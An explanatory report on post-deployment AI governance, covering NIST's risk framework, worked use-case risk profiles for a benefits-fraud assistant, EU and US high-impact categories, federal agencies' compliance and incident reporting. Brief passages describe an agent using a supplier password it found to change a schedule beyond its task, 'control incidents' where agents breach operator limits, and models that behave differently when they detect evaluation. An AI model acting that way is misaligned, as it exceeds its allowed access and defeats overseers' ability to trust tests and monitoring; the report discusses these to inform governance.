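# Governing AI systems after deployment: user feedback, use-case risk profiles and incident reporting

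## Why does AI risk have to be managed after release?

Post-deployment governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding and reducing the harm that AI systems cause once people are using them. It follows pre-release evaluation, in which a company tests a system under controlled conditions. For post-deployment governance, companies, standards bodies and legislators rely on feedback channels, risk profiles and incident reporting.

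A feedback channel is any way for users, other people affected by a system, or outside researchers to tell the responsible organisation about a problem. A risk profile is a written statement of the risks that matter and the controls that apply, either for one application in one setting (a use-case profile) or for a technology used in many sectors (a cross-sectoral profile). Incident reporting means telling regulators, other companies or the public what went wrong. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributes to harm, though official definitions differ. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Post-deployment monitoring is the wider term for systematically collecting information on a released system's behaviour and effects.

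### Who can see what

When an employer screens job applications with AI, the developer is the organisation that trained the AI model or built the screening system around it (EU law says "provider"). The employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use in its own operations, and its recruiters are the users. The applicants are affected persons, people whom the system's output affects whether or not they use it. A regulator enforces the law, in this case perhaps the law on discrimination in hiring.

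Several companies may share the developer's role. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Mistral Large, which Mistral trained and Microsoft hosts, and on which other firms can build applications. OpenAI, by contrast, trains and hosts its own models and also runs ChatGPT. A host processes every request, but its customers expect confidentiality, which limits what it can examine or pass on. The firm that builds the application receives the users' data. If the application screens job applicants, the employer using it knows whom it hired but has little insight into how the model works, and a rejected applicant may know only the outcome. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points out that AI often affects people without their knowledge.

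Technical access is just as uneven. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a scale on which a developer's own teams can inspect the model's internals and training data, regulators may be able to review documents or logs, and outside researchers and users can only try inputs and look at the outputs. Yet users and researchers often see behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests. Regulators can also lack more basic information. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that most governments did not know whether their own courts and utility companies were using AI. Use becomes even harder to monitor when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run it privately.

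### What testing before release misses

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. The report describes pre-release tests as valuable but inherently limited. The tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and the same model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions.

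Some failures come from uses that nobody planned for. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users steered it into posting abuse.

Updates also create risk, because a test covers only the version tested. An employer that approved a screening tool in March may be using a different model by June. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features in products they already used.

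Models are also used in different settings. As Vadlamani and colleagues note, teachers drafting lesson plans and programmers writing code may use the same model. An average score over all tasks can hide poor behaviour in one of them. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of guidance for organisations, suggests checking whether a measurement from one context holds in another and comparing performance before and after deployment.

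Testing before release can miss rare failures that would occur every day in a widely used system. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice at random, on average once in 100,000 conversations. A team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing the fault. It would need to test roughly 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily.

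AI agents add a further difficulty because they act on their own in pursuit of a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a company's software. An agent asked to arrange a delivery might find a supplier's password in a shared folder and use it to change the supplier's schedule. A test environment that contains no supplier would not reveal this. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a broader category, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so such incidents can also happen before release. It uses the term "super intelligence", which has been the US administration's word for all AI since September 2026 and implies nothing about a system's ability. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), for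 instance, is the agency's long-standing topic page on AI under a new title.

More testing would narrow some of these gaps, but it is expensive and would help less with two other problems. First, Rao and colleagues report that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Second, attackers adapt to safeguards. Vassilev (2026) proved in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive attempt to get round it. NIST concluded from this that developers should monitor and update their safeguards continuously.

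There is also some direct evidence of a gap between test results and performance in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that had scored about as well as more reliable ones on benchmarks, the field's standard tests.

### How the three tools are meant to work together

In principle the tools form a loop. The hiring example shows the steps.

The employer starts with a use-case profile. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) uses hiring as an example of one. The profile might list discrimination as a priority risk, set a limit on how far selection rates may differ between groups of applicants, and make a named person responsible for checking. Once the system is running, the employer compares the actual rates with that limit. Applicants can complain and have a person review their case, which can reveal errors that don't show up in the statistics, such as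 a system misreading foreign qualifications.

When a complaint is justified, the employer corrects the decision and tells the developer. If the fault is serious, an incident report also goes to a regulator or to other employers with the same product, who can then check their own records for the fault. To learn from the complaint, the employer then adds the new risk to its risk profile, and the developer adds the case to its pre-release tests.

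Every handover in this loop depends on one party telling another something the second could not see for itself. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) notes that those in charge of one part of an AI system's lifecycle often cannot fully see or control the other parts.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The most detailed general account of this loop in US guidance is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which the agency released in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector. It groups the work into four functions:

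- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and organisational culture, and runs through the other three.
- **Map** establishes the context: what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking the risks that mapping has identified.
- **Manage** covers deciding which risks to treat first, treating them, and responding when something goes wrong.

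Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, which describe outcomes an organisation should reach. Three subcategories correspond closely to the tools for use after release. Under MEASURE 3.3, organisations give end users and affected communities a way to "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and build what they learn into their evaluation of the system. MANAGE 4.1 covers plans for monitoring after deployment, including "mechanisms for capturing and evaluating input from users" and procedures for appeal, override, incident response and taking the system out of service. MANAGE 4.3 covers communicating incidents and errors to "relevant AI actors, including affected communities", and recording the response. For this, NIST suggests a database of reported errors, incidents and harms with dates, numbers of reports, severity and responses, according to *Framing the Risk Management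 Framework* by the advocacy group EPIC.

Other subcategories feed information from a system's use back into risk estimates and design. Under MAP 5.1, organisations estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, partly from public incident reports and outside feedback. Under GOVERN 5.2, the team behind a system regularly works "adjudicated feedback", meaning feedback that someone has assessed first, into its design.

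Some deployers have turned these phrases into working rules. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible AI use, cites GOVERN 5.1 and 5.2 and MANAGE 4.1. It requires a system's owner to be able to promise that a human will see any report of a wrong or misleading output, and that repeated problems will lead to changes. For higher-risk uses, users must also be able to pass a problem to a human for review.

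NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives limited control over organisations, because they may choose which categories to apply and NIST states that the actions in it are not a checklist. The framework is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST is now working on a new version, according to its website.

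### What practitioners say is missing

NIST AI 800-4 describes the state of monitoring practice. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) held three workshops: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. Staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring and listed the gaps and barriers mentioned in each.

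| Category | Question | A gap or barrier that NIST recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check outputs against arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Users ignore surveys, or only unhappy users answer |
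| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Other problems affect all six categories. Participants said they had no trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. The routes for sharing information were also immature, and one attendee asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities? Unclear still." Developers often learn how customers use their models only if a deployer tells them. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Monitoring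 takes money and staff, human reviewers struggle to keep pace with a growing service, and detailed logs can expose users' private lives. One participant described models with published weights as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

The lack of agreed standards matters even where data are plentiful. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The two sides disagreed because they had chosen different definitions of fairness.

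AI 800-4 is a survey of opinion and literature, so it shows what practitioners find difficult but not how often monitoring fails or how much harm results. The workshops were unrecorded, two of the three were by invitation, and the review included nothing published after June 2025. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the reverse was true of security. NIST's authors think that research may be neglecting how people interact with these systems.

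### The case for linking the data

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argued in 2024 that governments should take a leading role because different parties hold the information needed to judge AI's effects. They distinguish three kinds of information. Integration data, held mostly by hosts, show which sectors and applications use a model. Usage data, held mostly by the firms that build applications, show what people do with it. Impact and incident data show what happens to people as a result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same three categories.

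Each kind of data is hard to interpret alone. Fifty discrimination complaints about a hiring product would be much more alarming if it had screened a thousand applications than if it had screened ten million, and the people who complain do not know that number. Usage data might also show that many employers rely on the same few systems, in which case one bias could exclude the same applicants from many jobs. Stein and colleagues also want the data linked to specific remedies. They point to healthcare, where incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow.

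Under their proposals, a government could start by collecting public reports of AI harm, then ask companies for specific figures, such as how much each sector uses a model, and later make reporting major incidents compulsory. It could also support technical aids such as identifiers for AI agents, which would show which developer is accountable for an agent's actions.

The strongest objection to monitoring how people use AI is privacy. People type personal matters into chatbots, and Stein and Dunlop themselves warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom. They mention arguments for limiting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Companies would also be disclosing commercially sensitive figures, and detailed accounts of misuse could help future attackers. Stein and colleagues base their case for the benefits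 on experience in other industries, which they describe as at least partly successful. They leave it to future research to determine which kinds of AI monitoring work.

It is also not settled who should manage AI risk after release. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The bulletin announcing the results, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified.

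## What is a use-case risk profile, and how is one written?

NIST defines a use-case profile as an implementation of the AI Risk Management Framework's functions, categories and subcategories "for a specific setting or application". The profile reflects the organisation's requirements, resources and risk tolerance (how much risk it will accept). Two employers that buy the same tool for screening job applications may write different profiles, for instance because one hires ten people a year and the other ten thousand.

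NIST also defines two kinds of temporal profile. A current profile describes how an organisation manages AI now and the resulting risks, while a target profile describes the outcomes it needs to reach. The organisation compares the two to find gaps, ranks them by priority and writes an action plan to close them. For example, if the target profile calls for a monthly comparison of selection rates between groups of applicants and nobody does this now, the plan has to include assigning someone to do it, finding the data and setting a date.

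The idea of a profile came from cybersecurity. Pascoe (2022), in *Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?*, introduced AI profiles to a NIST workshop alongside existing profiles for the agency's Cybersecurity Framework. Those earlier profiles covered the financial sector, the smart electricity grid, and positioning and timing services.

NIST prescribes no template for AI profiles, so organisations are free to adapt them, but beginners have little to start from. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has written a five-page outline, the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*. It has sections for the profile's objective, scope and intended readers, and for whether it is a current or a target profile. The writer lists everyone with a stake in the system, including people it affects only indirectly, and names who may sign off tasks and who may accept a risk. For each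 stage of the system's life, the writer sets out the decisions to make, the staff and equipment needed, and the conditions for moving to the next stage.

A table then ranks the framework's subcategories by importance for a particular reader. In CSET's example, an organisation operating a system gives high priority to monitoring it in production and low priority to the rules on evaluations with human subjects. The template ends with plans for testing the profile with its users and updating it. The template covers responsibilities in more detail than harm, and has no separate section for estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be, so a writer has to add those estimates.

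### Writing a profile step by step

The following example and its figures are invented. A public agency uses an AI assistant to flag unemployment claims that look fraudulent. The agency receives 50,000 claims a month. Staff check every flagged claim, pay the ones they judge genuine and hold the rest for an investigation that takes several weeks.

The profile starts with the purpose and setting. The assistant flags claims for staff to check, but it does not refuse claims or set amounts. The agency records the model and version, the data the assistant reads and the number of staff who check its flags. It also lists what is out of scope, such as housing benefit, so that a manager who wants to extend the assistant to that area must write a new profile first.

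Next, the agency lists the people affected. Only its staff use the assistant, but it matters most to claimants, who never see it. A late payment also affects their families and landlords. Errors may be more likely for some claimants, such as those who have irregular work or write in a second language. Advice centres that help claimants may know about such problems before the agency does.

The agency then needs to estimate the likelihood and severity of each possible harm. Suppose the assistant wrongly flags 2% of all claims, or 1,000 a month, and staff catch half of these mistakes. The other 500 claimants wait weeks for money the agency owes them, and some miss a rent payment. The profile should state that the 2% is a share of all claims. If the assistant flags 2,500 claims a month, 40% of its flags are wrong, and the staff who check them should know that. The agency makes similar estimates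 for other harms, including fraud the assistant misses and leaks of personal data.

Even large organisations leave out this step. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 17 assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure such as water and energy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that none measured both the size of a harm and its probability, so no agency could fully match its countermeasures to the level of risk. The agencies had only 90 days and incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's recommendation to complete the guidance was still open in February 2026.

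After seeing the estimates, an official with the authority to accept risk sets a limit. In the example, the current profile records 500 people wrongly delayed each month, and the official sets a limit of 250, which the target profile records. The agency could close the gap by halving the assistant's wrongful flags to 1% of claims, or by having staff catch three quarters of the wrongful flags instead of half. If it can do neither, it has a reason to stop using the assistant.

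Catching more mistakes takes staff time, which may be scarce. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) called human review "untenable". If overworked staff in the example caught only a quarter of the mistakes, 750 people a month would wait for their money, even with the same model.

The agency chooses its priority controls to address the largest harms. It might show staff the reason for each flag, pay the undisputed part of a claim during an investigation, and send every claimant whose payment is on hold a letter explaining how to appeal. Someone also needs the power to switch the assistant off.

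The measures to watch include the number and length of wrongful delays and the number and outcome of appeals. The share of mistakes that staff catch is harder to measure, because a mistake they miss looks like a justified flag until the investigation ends. A second team could estimate it by rechecking a random sample of claims each month.

Finally, the profile lists events that require a revision, such as a new version of the model, a new source of data, a change in the benefit rules, a breach of the 250 limit or a cluster of similar appeals.

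### Same error rate, different risk

The profile would be very different if the same agency used the same model to draft its internal newsletter, even if the error rate were the same.

| | Flagging benefit claims | Drafting a newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly volume | 50,000 claims | 50 items |
| Share with an error | 2% | 2% |
| Errors a month | 1,000 | 1 |
| Errors left after staff catch half | 500 a month | 1 every two months |
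| Usual consequence | Weeks without income | A correction in the next issue |
| Reasonable controls | Staff checks, appeals, monthly measurement | An editor reads each item |

Volume explains only part of the difference. Even if the newsletter ran to 50,000 items a month, its 500 remaining errors would embarrass the agency but rarely cause anyone to miss a rent payment. The model's benchmark score would be the same in both columns, so the agency could not use it to decide which controls it needed.

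### When appeals change the profile

Some months later, the agency's appeals team notices that people who file in a second language make up a tenth of claimants but a quarter of those who win their appeals.

This is only a clue, since people who struggle with the language of an official letter may also be less likely to appeal. The agency therefore rechecks a random sample of flagged claims from each group. It finds that the assistant wrongly flags 5% of second-language claims (250 out of 5,000 a month) and about 1.7% of all other claims (750 out of 45,000). The overall rate is still 2%, so the agency's monthly figures had not shown that second-language claimants faced three times the risk of everyone else.

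Staff trace the fault to the assistant's habit of treating small differences in wording between a claimant's form and an employer's statement as a sign of fraud. The agency revises the profile in several places:

- It adds second-language claimants as a group at higher risk and sets a limit on the difference between groups.
- It no longer accepts a difference in wording as the only ground for a flag.
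- It sends letters about held claims in the claimant's own language.
- It reports wrongful flags by language group every month.

It also reviews the earlier claims, pays any that are still being wrongly delayed, and reports the fault to the developer, since other customers may have it too.

If the change brings the second-language rate down to 1.7%, the assistant will make about 167 fewer wrongful flags a month. If staff still catch half of the wrongful flags, about 83 fewer people will be wrongly delayed. That leaves roughly 417 wrongful delays a month, well above the limit of 250, so the agency still needs better accuracy or more staff.

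### Use categories in the EU AI Act

An organisation that writes its own profile also decides how serious the use is, and it may have reasons to judge leniently. Some laws and orders limit that choice by naming certain uses in advance and attaching duties to them.

The EU AI Act does this with its high-risk category. A system can fall into the category because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify under Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition. Annex III also covers public authorities' decisions on essential benefits, so it would probably include the claims assistant. The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, after a delay that EU legislators agreed in 2026.

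A listed use is not always legally high-risk. Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider (developer) may certify that its system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

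According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its draft guidelines. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which would probably rule out an assistant that looks for signs of fraud in individuals' claims. It also does not cover an AI agent made up of several harmless steps if the agent as a whole fails the test.

The Act's categories depend on a system's intended purpose, and under the draft guidelines regulators would judge that purpose by how the provider presents its product. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising or sample code makes such uses easy to foresee.

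### The US government's "high-impact" category

The US government has a comparable category, called "high-impact", for its own use of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created it in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a similar memorandum from the Biden administration. Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, or access to jobs and government services.

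The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when they meet that test, including deciding on benefits and detecting fraud against government services. US states process unemployment claims, and M-25-21 would not bind the agency in the example if it were a state agency. A federal agency using the same assistant to process claims for its own benefits would have to start by presuming that the use is high-impact.

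Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to a high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate the system.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, and use it in decisions about the system.

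The impact assessment resembles a use-case profile. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, the possible effects on people's rights and a schedule for reassessment. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop it. But the memorandum gives agencies considerable discretion. They need to monitor only "where feasible" and offer appeals only "when appropriate". Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. An agency may also decide that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact, if an official records the reasons.

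### Did agencies comply?

M-25-21 was still in force in September 2026, when an inspector general assessed the Small Business Administration against it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement the minimum practices.

Agencies' records were far from complete as that date approached. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish each year. For 2025, agencies listed more than 3,600 uses and classed 445, about 12%, as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had begun publishing the 2025 lists in January 2026, so some of the gaps may have been unfinished work. Agencies also write the lists themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include.

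Results after the deadline were mixed. The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had completed the required entries for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use, and the State Department gave no information on appeals for either of its two. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and DHS, had posted no update. USDA's inspector general found that the department had also missed the deadline and had put AI adoption ahead of governance and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. The department's IT office agreed with the finding and all four recommendations (USDA OIG, 2026).

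Several agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI tools. The Environmental Protection Agency moved a records system out of the high-impact category, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools. In its new list, published in July, more than three months late, DHS downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards previously recorded for it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS also relabelled a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although it reported that the tool had been operational since September 2025. It made one change in the other direction, raising an airport-security tool to high-impact and describing its safeguards, but marked the appeals requirement as not applicable.

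A downgrade can be correct, and most classifications have been stable. Among the uses that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, agencies kept 175 in the stricter category, moved 32 out and moved eight in. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said they made the change because the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. Friedler thinks it would be easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

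The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, defended a narrow reading in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM thinks agencies have been too cautious. In OPM's view, the justification for a decision comes from the official, not the AI, if the official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work. The minimum practices would then not apply to most uses of AI to evaluate job applicants. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI's summary or recommendation can heavily influence who gets a job, even when a person makes the decision.

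The OMB memorandum gives each side some support. It recognises that AI can contribute to a decision without being its principal basis, but it also states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. In the benefits example, staff check every flag before holding a payment, so the agency could argue that its own officials supply the basis for each delay. Yet those staff miss half of the assistant's mistakes. Under OPM's reasoning, the agency might not have to offer the appeals or do the monitoring that exposed the language problem.

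A dispute of this kind arose at the Small Business Administration, which was piloting a Palantir model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the agency's inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had left the pilot off its public list. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

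These reviews show that many agencies missed the deadline or recorded their safeguards poorly. They cannot show whether people fared better at the agencies that complied, because they examined documents and procedures. They suggest that a fixed category protects people only if someone other than the system's owner checks the classification.

### Can anyone profile a general-purpose model?

The main objection to use-case profiles is that many AI products no longer have a single use. A general-purpose model can summarise a meeting, draft a letter to a claimant and give an opinion on whether the claimant is lying, all in the same chat. Its developer cannot foresee every setting in which it will be used, and a profile written for one task gives little information about the risks of another.

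Defenders of profiles can reply that the deployer knows things the developer doesn't. The benefits agency knows its claimants, its staffing and the harm a late payment causes, whichever model it uses. M-25-21 also allows an agency without access to a model's internals to test it by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. EU law puts some of the responsibility on whoever chooses the use. Paul, Weiss notes that a business that configures a general-purpose model for an Annex III purpose may become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow.

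This reply works well when the deployer builds the model into a fixed process, as in the benefits example. It is much weaker when an employer simply gives its staff a chatbot, because the deployer may then know little more than the developer about how people use it. Such deployments are now common. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large federal agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

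The VA completed the entries for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses, but its list covered tools with a defined job far better than it covered a general chat tool that staff were using for medical work. According to FedScoop, the department's inspector general found that its AI leaders had likened generative AI to a search engine and put quick access to chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. The inspector general also found that the leaders did not acknowledge that staff were using the tools for high-impact work, and that the department had no process for monitoring the effects on patient safety.

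A deployer can reduce this problem by treating each consequential task as a separate use. It can state which tasks staff may give the chatbot, ask them regularly what they use it for, and check a sample of conversations as far as privacy allows. When a new task appears, the deployer writes a separate profile for it. M-25-21 takes a similar approach to a "significant modification", which includes a significant change in the context, scope or purpose of a system's use, even if the software stays the same. An agency must reassess a high-impact use after such a change, but it can do so only if it notices the change.

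The reply also doesn't cover people who use a chatbot privately. Someone who asks one at home whether to appeal against a benefits decision has no employer or agency to write a profile. The company that runs the chatbot is both developer and deployer, and it serves millions of people who use it for different purposes. It can write profiles for the most common or most dangerous uses, such as medical advice. For the rest, it needs a profile organised around the technology, such as NIST's Generative AI Profile.

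## What do cross-sectoral risk profiles add, and are they used?

A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many sectors share. NIST's examples are large language models (the models behind chatbots), cloud services and purchasing.

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a benefits agency use the same language model to summarise documents. In all three places, the model sometimes invents facts because it writes by predicting likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. Each organisation could discover this itself and add it to its own use-case profile, but a shared description saves them the work and gives them one name for the fault when they report it to the developer.

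Some risks are hard to see from inside one organisation. If several organisations depend on the same model, a faulty update could disrupt them all on the same day, but each would record only its own failure. NIST calls this kind of dependence "algorithmic monoculture".

The developer may also be the only party able to fix the fault. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) therefore proposed a profile for the few largest general-purpose systems. Their developers would bear some of the cost, and the many firms building on those systems would benefit. The paper cited as a precedent NIST's cybersecurity profile for ransomware, which covers a type of attack rather than an industry.

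A shared description leaves out the consequences of errors, which vary with the use even when the error rate is the same. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, similarly notes in a framework for its examiners that a simple agent allowed to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI changes risks that banks already manage, such as bad loans. The framework still lists considerations specific to AI, mainly for generative systems and agents.

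### Inside the Generative AI Profile

The best-known cross-sectoral profile is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also called AI 600-1. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the profile. NIST staff and guest researchers wrote it with help from a working group that anyone could join online. According to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the agency combined the group's work with responses to a request for information, then revised the draft after public comment.

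The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
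| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | The effects of the computing power that models use |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups, or outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unwarranted distrust or emotional attachment |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
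| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models or software that nobody can trace or has properly vetted |

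NIST included twelve risks, all of which it saw evidence for in 2024, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The twelve do not include an agent breaching its operator's limits without being instructed to, which NIST, NSA and CISA addressed in separate guidance in October 2026.

NIST suggests more than 200 actions for these risks. Each has a code linking it to a subcategory of the AI Risk Management Framework. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under GOVERN 1.3. Tags show which of the twelve risks an action addresses, and each subcategory lists the kinds of work involved, such as development, deployment or procurement. NIST does not expect every organisation to take every action.

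The working group concentrated on four areas:

- **Governance** covers policies, responsibilities and oversight, including oversight of suppliers.
- **Content provenance** covers ways to trace where a text, image or recording came from, such as watermarks.
- **Pre-deployment testing** covers measuring a system's performance and risks before release.
- **Incident disclosure** covers recording what went wrong and telling others.

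This focus left some subcategories with no suggested actions and others with a somewhat unbalanced set. Under MEASURE 3.3, the subcategory on problem reports and appeals, three of the five suggested actions concern content provenance or transparency about digital content, and none explains how to run an appeal. An action on user feedback and recourse appears under GOVERN 3.2 instead, but it recommends having a policy without describing one.

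### From a risk to an action

NIST defines confabulation as confident but false output, including output that contradicts the user's material or the system's own earlier statements. It attributes this to how generative models imitate statistical patterns in their training data. In its example, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

A hospital that wanted to use a model for such summaries could follow the confabulation tag through the profile:

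1. Before approving the system, set a minimum standard of performance (GV-1.3-002).
2. Compare candidate models on benchmarks, and check claims about their abilities with sound methods (MS-2.3-001 and MS-2.3-002).
3. Evaluate the system in realistic conditions (MS-4.2-002).
4. Monitor it for confabulation after deployment, and check that the monitoring works (MG-4.1-002).
5. Record reported errors, near misses and harm (MG-4.3-002).
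6. Retrain or withdraw a model that performs outside the limits (MG-3.2-009).

NIST leaves the limits on errors to the hospital, which has to set them in its use-case profile. One wrong appointment date in a thousand summaries might be tolerable, but one missed penicillin allergy might not be.

The tags are also an imperfect guide. A hospital that filtered the list for confabulation would miss two of the most relevant actions, comparing outputs with known facts (MP-2.3-001) and using fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003), because both are tagged only for information integrity.

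### What the profile recommends on incidents

The appendix on incident disclosure defines an AI incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to injury (including psychological harm), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition includes both harm to one person and discrimination that builds up over many decisions.

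NIST wrote in 2024 that formal channels for reporting AI incidents did not exist and that cases for public databases were chosen ad hoc. It suggested that organisations draw up reporting guidelines that make clear who is responsible for what. It also suggested that they log and analyse incidents, keep version histories, share information regularly and review the plugins and other outside components their systems use.

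Suggested action GV-4.3-002 proposes a minimum set of fields for an incident report, including the system, the reporter, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. Others suggest that organisations review whether their response to an incident worked (MG-4.3-001) and report the incident to an authority where the law requires it (MG-4.3-003). The profile sets no deadline or severity threshold. In November 2026, NIST still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

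### Has NIST revised it?

NIST promised in 2024 to update the profile as evidence of new risks appeared. In June 2026, NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still had the profile's July 2024 edition. The agency's general AI page, updated on 30 September, still listed the underlying framework. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that the framework remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025.

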